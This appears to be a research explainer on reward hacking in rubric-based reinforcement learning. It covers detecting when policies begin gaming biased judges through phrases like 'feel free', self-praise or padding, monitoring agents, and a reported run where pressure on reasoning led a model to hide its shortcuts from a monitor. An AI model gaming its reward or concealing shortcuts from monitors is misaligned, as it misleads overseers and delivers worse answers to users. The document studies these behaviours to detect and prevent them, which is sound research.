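Warning signs are hard to test because, in an ordinary run, nobody knows exactly when gaming began or which weakness caused it. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues published an environment in which both are known, the Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL (CHERRL). It uses two judges for each rollout. One grades the answer against the rubric, which gives the clean score. The other only checks whether the answer has a particular feature, and the bonus is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't:

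reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

Suppose the feature is the closing phrase "feel free." Adding "Feel free to ask questions" to any version of the water notice would raise its reward by 0.5 without making the notice more useful. The clean score is never the whole reward, but it remains available for comparison. It comes from an ordinary model judge, so it is an imperfect measure of quality.

Wang and colleagues tested four biases, each on an instruction-following dataset (VerInstruct) and on HealthBench:

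- **wording**, such as "empower" in VerInstruct answers or "feel free" in medical ones;
- **tone**, such as a polite or reassuring closing remark;
- **self-praise**, such as a statement that the answer meets the user's needs;
- **format**, which in VerInstruct meant a fixed structure in three parts.

They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO in all eight settings. They tracked the average difference between the reward and the clean score, and the share of top-scoring answers that had the feature. They dated the start of gaming to the first step where both exceeded a threshold. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 threshold combinations and used the most common result as the onset, with the earliest and latest as a range.

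| Dataset | Bias | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Wording | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Wording | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The policy never exploited the other two biases, tone in VerInstruct and format in HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features were so rare in the policy's answers that exploiting them would have taken more training. This is plausible, but they did not train for longer to check. A run without gaming may therefore mean that the policy has not yet learned to exploit the reward's weakness.

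### Why the policy finds some biases sooner

The odds ratio in the table measures whether a feature tends to accompany good answers. Wang and colleagues calculated it from the first 60 steps, before any gaming, and counted an answer as successful if its clean score was above 0.5:

odds ratio = odds of the feature in successful answers ÷ odds in unsuccessful answers

If "feel free" occurred in 20% of successful answers and 10% of unsuccessful ones, the odds would be 0.25 and 0.11, and the odds ratio would be 2.25. A ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful answers.

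On both datasets, the biases with higher ratios had earlier onsets. Because GRPO reinforces whole rollouts, a phrase that often occurs in good answers becomes more common along with them, even before the bonus has much effect. The policy then collects the bonus more often. Self-praise mostly occurred in poor answers, so rewarding quality initially worked against it.

However, none of the measured ratios is far above 1, so the evidence that the policy is slow to find features of poor answers is stronger than the evidence that it is quick to find features of good ones. The results also come from only six runs, though the relationship held when Wang and colleagues repeated some of them with bonus weights of 0.3 and 1.0. For a developer, the results suggest looking first at harmless habits that good answers already have, such as friendly closings and tidy headings.

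Once gaming had begun, most of the biases spread quickly, with the feature becoming at least 40% more common within 100 steps. The format bias in VerInstruct spread more slowly. Format was also the feature the policy produced least reliably on request, succeeding in 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the others. Changing the size of the bonus barely affected how fast the format spread.

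The damage showed up on tests close to the training task, but not always on general ones:

| Model | IFBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Trained on VerInstruct without a bias | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Trained on VerInstruct with the self-praise bias | 23.7 | 10.5 |

A developer who evaluated only on Arena-Hard would have preferred the model that had learned to praise itself. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge shares some of the preferences the policy had learned to exploit.

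### Finding the onset in the training log

Wang and colleagues also used CHERRL to test a language-model agent that searches training logs for reward hacking. They gave the agent the rubric and each rollout's step number, prompt, answer and total reward, but not the clean score, the bonus or any description of the bias.

The agent can read answers, compute statistics and write its own Python programs. In successful searches, it compared answers from early and late in training, guessed what the shortcut was and counted how often it occurred at several steps. It then examined the period when the count began to rise. In an exploratory run, an agent using a different model compared only the beginning and end of a log. It recognized the gaming but dated its start to step 631, where the shortcut was obvious, instead of step 116, where it began.

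The comparison included a simpler monitor, which reads three examples, including the policy's written reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

| Run | Reference onset | Agent | Simple monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 75 | Missed |
| HealthBench, wording | 91 | 86 | Missed |
| VerInstruct, wording | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 454 | Missed |
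| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 332 |

The agent found all six onsets, with an average error of 20 steps. Four of its estimates fell within the reference range, and the other two were five and six steps early. Most of the error came from the format run, where gaming emerged so gradually that the range covers 142 steps. General-purpose coding agents also detected gaming in every run but were less accurate about when it began. The simple monitor still missed three runs when it could see the rewards, so seeing the score did not make up for not comparing answers across steps. The detection agent cost about five cents per run.

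These results don't show how often the agent raises false alarms, because Wang and colleagues scored it only on runs that contained gaming. They could have included the two runs in which the policy never exploited the bias. The agent also read complete logs after training had ended. A developer who wants to stop a run partway through needs a detector that works without the answers from later in training.

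Its explanations were less reliable than its dates. It attributed the medical wording run to growing length, though it cited "feel free" as evidence, and described the tone run as padding with remarks about the answer. A developer who acted on the first explanation might have added a length penalty without fixing the real weakness. All the biases in CHERRL also leave visible patterns in the text, whereas a policy that learned to make confident false claims about lead might not produce any phrase that could be counted.

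### Reading the policy's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes mention in it that they are taking a shortcut. The reasoning can therefore reveal reward hacking that isn't visible in the answer alone, but only if training doesn't discourage the model from mentioning its shortcuts.

An analysis by Google suggests what happens when it does. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present the company's approach to safety for one of its models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes an existing small training run, not used for any released model, in which training acted directly on the written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

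| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to reward hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A monitor that counted suspicious terms in the reasoning would have shown a large improvement, even though the solutions suggested more gaming. The reasoning was still useful, since the model was still mentioning almost two-thirds of its shortcuts by the end, but those mentions were misleading about the trend.

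In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grading process, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions. A rubric judge that reads the reasoning along with the answer could create similar pressure by giving lower scores to rollouts in which the model admits to a shortcut. Developers who want to use the reasoning as a warning sign should therefore show the training judge only the final answer.

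## Changing the reward so that gaming pays less

When monitoring shows that a policy has begun to game its reward, a developer can return to an earlier checkpoint. But further training on the same reward will probably lead to the same exploit, so continuing the run requires a different reward. A stronger training judge gives less undeserved credit, but it can't penalize faults that the rubric leaves out. When the reward comes from program checks, CALIF's likelihood limits help preserve answer quality. Yoon and colleagues compared answers on IFBench, where CALIF's had a win rate of 78.1% against those from training on checks alone, with ties counting as half a win. Most other remedies apply to rubrics and differ a good deal in cost.

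### Penalizing known faults

The simplest change is to add a criterion penalizing a fault that has already appeared. After their policy, a Llama 4 Maverick model, learned to praise its own answers, He and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric in their method, Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning (RIFL). One requires a clean response without "weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation," and the other requires a complete last sentence. An answer earns 1 if it meets every criterion and 0 otherwise, so a sentence of self-praise reduces the reward to 0.

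He and colleagues report that the two criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments. When they removed the criteria, self-praise and overlong answers came back. They give examples but no counts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Self-praise is a good target for a penalty because it is visible in the text and rarely useful. The negative criteria that did not help in earlier medical experiments covered mistakes that are harder to predict or judge. RIFL's criteria would not help with Answer D, the correct notice with unrequested advice, because the answer's false claim about lead is neither self-evaluation nor an unfinished sentence. Under the notice's original four criteria, only D among Answers A to D would earn any reward, because A, the good paraphrase, names no contact.

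Catch-all criteria have had mixed results. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* reports that adding a fixed set of general requirements to human-written rubrics raised the win rate on Arena-Hard from 52.4% to 53.8% but lowered it on AlpacaEval from 46.4% to 44.4%.

He et al. also trained the judge. Experts marked which criteria an answer met and explained why. The judge first learned to imitate these assessments on about 5,000 prompts, then received a reward for matching the experts' verdicts on about 14,000. Its agreement with experts, measured by F1 score, rose from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as the 0.723 of OpenAI's o3-mini. The trained judge seemed harder to mislead, but the evidence for this again consists of examples.

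The all-or-nothing rule may have helped too, because it prevents easy criteria from offsetting a missed essential one. On AdvancedIF, the share of answers meeting every criterion rose from 51.4% to 58.1% with this rule and to 53.6% when the reward was the fraction of criteria met. AdvancedIF also scores answers all-or-nothing, which gives the all-or-nothing reward an advantage. On one of the test's three parts, conversations in which earlier instructions still apply, the fractional reward did better (64.4% against 56.4%).

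### Dropping criteria at random

Rubric Dropout requires no knowledge of the exploit, whereas a criterion against self-praise helps only after someone has noticed self-praise. *Rubric Dropout* argues that a fixed rubric is easy to game because it rewards the same shortcut at every step. For instance, a policy can satisfy "well-organized" on every prompt by opening each answer with a tidy list, whatever the list contains.

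At each training step, the program removes a random share of a prompt's criteria, keeping at least three, and calculates the usual weighted average from the rest. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

Suppose the program drops the contact criterion from the water notice's rubric for one step. Answers A and D then both score 10/10. In a group of Answers A to D, D's advantage falls from +1.20 to +0.95 and A's rises from +0.69 to +0.95, so the phone number doesn't put D ahead in this step. D's advantage is still positive, however, and removing criteria does nothing about its unrequested advice, which no criterion covers.

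The program must drop the same criteria for every rollout of a prompt. Suppose two rollouts are identical to A, and the program scores the first without the contact criterion and the second without the criterion on day and time. The first gets a reward of 10/10 and the second gets 5/7, so GRPO would reinforce the first and discourage the second even though the texts are the same.

Dropout hardly changes which answers the reward favors on average. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropping a share f of the criteria just multiplies the average advantage by 1 − f. What changes is the noise:

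variance of the advantage = f × (1 − f) × Σ (weight × difference)²

The difference is the answer's verdict on a criterion minus the group's average verdict. Suppose an answer leads its group by 6 points and f is 0.5. Its average lead under dropout is then 3 points. If the lead comes from a single criterion, it is 6 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation is 3. If it comes from six criteria worth one point each, the standard deviation is 1.2. The model should therefore learn an exploit that depends on one criterion more slowly than it learns to write broadly better answers.

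The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. The same noise would affect a legitimate advantage that depends on one important criterion, such as the day and time in the notice.

### Dropping near-duplicates together

Rubrics often contain several versions of one requirement. A medical rubric in the study covers nursemaid's elbow, an injury of small children, and has three criteria about the age at which it becomes rare. One rewards giving the ages, another explaining the reason, and the third including a section titled "Upper Age Limit." If the program drops each criterion independently with a probability of 50%, all three disappear together only 12.5% (0.5³) of the time. If it always drops exactly eight of the rubric's 16 criteria, this falls to 10%. In the remaining cases, at least one of the three still rewards the same content.

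A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria as a unit about 50% of the time. Before training, a program turns each criterion into an embedding and links pairs with a similarity of at least 0.62. Linked criteria form a block. The program splits up very large blocks because their criteria may share only a broad topic.

### How much dropout helps

The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics. The table gives the held-out judge's average score over steps 400 to 600. By then, scores had begun to fall in the 8-billion-parameter runs without dropout.

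| Policy size and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

When the program removed half the criteria, false credit also fell. In science, the share of criteria that only the training judge accepted dropped from 37.3% to 29.5% for the largest model. The reward on training prompts hardly changed.

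Dropout slowed the hacking but did not end it. The largest model's science score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The peak scores with and without dropout were closer together than the late scores, at 69.8 and 67.5 in science and 31.5 and 31.2 in medicine. A developer who monitors the run and keeps the best checkpoint would therefore gain much less from dropout than one who keeps a late checkpoint.

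The medical results are also less certain than they look in the table. Training with half the criteria dropped was repeated only in the 4-billion-parameter medical setting, where the second run scored 23.1 instead of 26.2, no better than training without dropout. This 3.1-point difference between identical settings is larger than the largest model's medical gain. The seven-point gain in science is more convincing, though it also comes from one run.

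Block Dropout did better than ordinary dropout in all six settings, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point difference comes from a comparison with that weak repeat.

Dropping too many criteria can lower the score. With 60% removed, the largest model scored 27.7 on the medical evaluation, slightly below the run without dropout. Giving more weight to criteria on which the rollouts differ did worse still, at 27.0. These criteria give GRPO the clearest signal, but they may also be the ones that the policy is learning to exploit. The researchers tested a simplified version of this weighting method, so the original might do better.

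### Writing new criteria during training

Dropout can only vary criteria that already exist. Penalizing D's advice requires a new criterion, which a language model can write once such answers appear. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* introduced a method called OnlineRubrics, which repeats these steps throughout training:

1. The current policy and an earlier version of it each write eight answers to a prompt. The earlier version is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step.
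2. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answers in eight pairs and turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria with weights. Its instructions ask for criteria that separate helpful answers from those that game the system.
3. A further step merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. The training judge scores the rollouts on both the original and the new criteria.

Comparing A with D might produce the criterion "Includes only advice that the manager asked for." A criterion from the actual runs, "avoids over-specification and over-enumeration," would also count against D.

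The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts with human-written rubrics. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did not supply the reward, then graded answers to other prompts using human-written rubrics. The other columns are win rates in percent:

| Criteria used in training | Test rubrics | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
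| Human-written only | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| With additions from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| With additions from pairs | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Criteria from pairs gave the best results on every measure here, though on the test rubrics they were barely ahead of criteria from single answers. Adjusting for length shrinks their gain over human-written rubrics on AlpacaEval from 8.6 points to 2.4. Longer answers probably explain much of the unadjusted gain, which is a concern because padding is a common exploit. The study doesn't measure how much gaming the new criteria prevented.

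Shao and colleagues trained their research agent, DR Tulu, with criteria that change during training. Before training, a language model searches the web and writes initial criteria for each question, and these apply throughout the run. At every step, GPT-4.1 reads all the rollouts for a question, including the retrieved text, and writes new positive criteria that reward useful content found in some rollouts and negative criteria that penalize undesirable behavior such as copying sources word for word.

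To limit the number of criteria, the program discards any on which all rollouts score the same. From the rest, it keeps those with the largest standard deviation in scores.

Removing the changing criteria lowered the average on three tests by up to 2 points, and the gap grew as training went on. This is a small part of the total benefit, since reinforcement learning as a whole raised DR Tulu's average on four tests from 53.9 to 65.6. The initial criteria also mattered. In a separate experiment without changing criteria, 500 steps of training raised the average from 54.7 to 56.7 with criteria based on search results, and to 55.6 with criteria written without a search.

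The method doesn't depend on a strong model to write and apply the criteria. When Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu was trained from, did both jobs, the average score after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 when the GPT models did them.

### How changing criteria can drift

New criteria can introduce new weaknesses. Suppose the model that writes the criteria rewards D's instructions about clean, covered containers by adding "Tells residents how to store water safely." The policy then writes more advice, which the criteria-writing model can turn into more positive criteria. After many steps, the rubric could describe a water safety leaflet.

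The OnlineRubrics paper proves that the error in the policy's update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria, so adding a criterion that matters lowers this limit. But the proof assumes that every criterion in the rubric belongs there, and the criterion about storage would add an error of its own.

DR Tulu's selection rule may also drop criteria that are still needed. Once no rollout copies its sources, every rollout scores the same on the criterion against copying, so the program discards that criterion. The policy could then start copying again until GPT-4.1 writes a similar one. The permanent initial criteria prevent this only for faults they already cover.

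Changing criteria also make a run harder to monitor, because a falling reward may mean either worse answers or harder criteria. Shao and colleagues found that a higher reward in training did not necessarily mean better test results. A fixed set of test rubrics is therefore even more important with this method than with a fixed reward. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* used a fixed set of human-written test rubrics that never included the new criteria.

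### Comparing answers with each other

A judge may find it hard to say whether a story deserves 6 or 7 out of 10, but easier to say which of two stories has the better plot. Motwani and colleagues use such comparisons in Rubric Curriculum RL (RcRL). For each criterion, a frozen copy of the starting model compares every pair of rollouts, and a rollout's reward is its win rate:

reward on one criterion = number of other rollouts it beats ÷ (number of rollouts − 1)

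The curriculum adds criteria to training one at a time. The newest criterion has a weight of 1/2, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. When the thirteenth enters, each of the earlier twelve has a weight of only 1/24.

Suppose training on the water notice began with completeness and readability, and accuracy is now the third criterion. On completeness, the judge ranks the answers D, A, B, C. On readability the order is A, C, D, B, and on accuracy it is A, B, D, C. The win rates are:

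| Answer | Completeness | Readability | Accuracy | Reward before accuracy enters | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: good paraphrase | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| B: broken text | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| C: days swapped | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| D: correct notice plus unrequested advice | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

RcRL uses a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. The average win rate is always 0.5, so D's advantage falls from +0.17 to 0 when accuracy is added. The update then makes the false claim about lead neither more nor less likely.

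Win rates can still distinguish between rollouts when an absolute judge would give them all full marks. Motwani and colleagues also argue that win rates are harder to game because their average cannot rise. That can't be the whole explanation, since GRPO already subtracts the group's average from absolute scores. A disadvantage of the constant average is that win rates don't change if all the rollouts get worse together.

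Comparisons help only if the judge tends to prefer the better answer. Motwani and colleagues express the expected gain from letting a judge choose between two rollouts as a product:

gain = average difference in quality × (judge's accuracy − 1/2)

Here accuracy gives more weight to pairs that differ more in quality. With an average difference in quality of 0.2 and an accuracy of 80%, the gain is 0.06. If the policy starts producing text that misleads the judge and accuracy falls to 40%, the gain becomes −0.02, and training on the judge's choices makes answers worse. If all the rollouts are equally good, the gain is zero however skilled the judge is.

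### Results on stories

Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction, using eight rollouts per prompt and 13 criteria. To decide how often to add a criterion, they first trained models on one criterion at a time. Performance on that criterion kept rising for 200 steps, but overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined. They therefore introduced a new criterion every 100 steps.

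On FictionBench, where GPT-5.2 compares stories in pairs, the model trained with RcRL beat the original about 75% of the time by step 1,300. With an ordinary rubric reward, the win rate leveled off early, between 55% and 65%. Each win rate is an average over five runs. RcRL's stories were also less repetitive than the original model's, while training with the ordinary reward increased repetition and sometimes produced stray symbols in the middle of a sentence.

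Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model had written them. They preferred RcRL's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time and showed no significant preference for longer ones. Their agreement was moderate (kappa = 0.548), as is common for judgments of creative writing.

On another test, Creative Writing v3, Claude Opus 4.5 chose RcRL's stories over the original model's in 59.2% of comparisons but gave them a slightly lower average rubric score (40.0 against 40.8).

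### Comparison or curriculum?

RcRL changes two things at once, so Motwani and colleagues also trained models with only one of the changes. The story columns give win rates against the original model as judged by GPT-5.2, and the last column gives the improvement on HealthBench:

| Scoring | Criteria | FictionBench | Creative Writing v3 | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | All at once | 57.5% | 61.1% | +8.3% |
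| Absolute | All at once, with random dropout | 65.7% | 55.4% | – |
| Comparison | All at once | 69.6% | 68.2% | – |
| Absolute | Curriculum | 55.7% | 61.4% | +13.4% |
| Comparison | Curriculum | 73.9% | 69.3% | +14.6% |

For stories, most of the improvement comes from having the judge compare answers instead of giving absolute scores. On FictionBench, comparison raised the win rate by 12.1 points without the curriculum and by 18.2 with it. The curriculum added 4.3 points with comparison and nothing with absolute scores. Three runs with the criteria in random order scored between 73.9% and 81.0%, all above the run without a curriculum, so the curriculum probably helps on this test. On Creative Writing v3, the same three runs varied too widely to show any effect, from 51.4% to 72.1%.

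The pattern is reversed in medicine, where the curriculum with absolute scores achieved almost the full improvement. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can reliably check whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, so comparing two answers adds little. They drew the 13 medical criteria partly from HealthBench's own rubrics, which may have helped every run that used those criteria.

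The ordinary dropout baseline gained on one story test and lost on the other. This result and the uneven medical results in *Rubric Dropout* suggest that dropout's benefit depends heavily on the task.

### Training a critic to find the fault

The rubric methods described so far use a list of things to check, chosen either in advance or at each step. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a second language model, called a critic, to look for the most likely fault in each answer. An external check then determines whether the fault is real. If it is, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed.

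RLAC approximates a strict reward in which an answer succeeds only if it has no faults. An answer's reward is then its lowest verdict on any possible criterion, and a good critic finds that verdict without checking the other criteria. Adding twenty true facts about water to Answer C, which swaps the two days, raised its precision above Answer A's. Under RLAC, C would still get a reward of 0 as long as the critic picked out the wrong day.

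Wu and colleagues tested the method on short biographies, with FActScore checking the critic's chosen claims against Wikipedia. They compared it with a method that checks every claim. For biographies of eight sentences by Qwen3-8B, the results were:

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| Reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
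| Every claim checked | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC reached slightly higher accuracy with 5.7 times fewer checks. For four-sentence biographies, which contain fewer claims, it used only 4.4 times fewer. FActScore both supplied the reward and measured the final result, so these scores cannot show FActScore's own errors.

The critic has to keep learning. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, Wu and colleagues also tried a critic that they did not train:

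| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
| Fixed critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
| Trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |
| Trained critic, random verdicts from the check | 19.8 | 12.8 | 0.607 |

The fixed critic gave the highest precision, but the policy avoided its criticism partly by stating fewer facts, as in Answer G, "Water off Tuesday." With a trained critic, the policy stated more correct facts than before training. The last row shows that a critic is useless if the check that confirms its objections is unreliable.

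This requirement limits the method, because there is no source for checking whether a story's ending is weak, as there is for checking someone's birthplace on Wikipedia. Wu and colleagues expect the approach to extend to stories, though they tested it only on factual writing and programming. Checking a story would require another model as a judge, and the policy could learn to mislead it.

### Choosing a remedy

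The remedies differ most in how much judging they add and what they need from people. The table assumes eight rollouts per prompt and a judge that grades a whole rubric in one call.

| Remedy | Judging at each step | Human input | People rated the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIFL | Two more criteria per answer | Someone to notice the fault, and expert labels to train the judge | No |
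| Rubric Dropout | Nothing extra | None beyond the existing rubric | No |
| OnlineRubrics | Eight comparisons per prompt, a merging step and about eight more criteria | Human-written starting rubrics | No |
| DR Tulu's changing criteria | One call per prompt to write criteria, and more criteria to grade | None for the criteria | No |
| RcRL | 28 comparisons per prompt for each active criterion | A short general rubric | Yes |
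| RLAC | A critic and a few external checks per answer | None, but a reliable source of evidence | No |

RcRL's compute use grows fastest with the number of rollouts. With all 13 criteria active, eight rollouts require 364 comparisons per prompt, and 16 would require 1,560. Each comparison takes little compute because the judge is as small as the policy, and a training run took one to three days. Motwani and colleagues suggest replacing the full set of comparisons with a tournament for larger groups, but they have not tested this.

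If a developer already has a rubric, dropout and a criterion against self-praise are the easiest changes to try because they take almost no extra work. If the main problem is that the rubric omits something, neither is likely to be enough, and adding criteria for what is missing is a better choice. Comparisons are most promising for stories and other texts that are hard to score on an absolute scale. RLAC suits factual writing when checking every claim would be impractical.

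These recommendations are tentative because few experiments compare the remedies on the same task, and most of the evidence comes from model judges. RcRL's human study found that people preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's, but it did not compare them with stories from a model trained on a fixed rubric.
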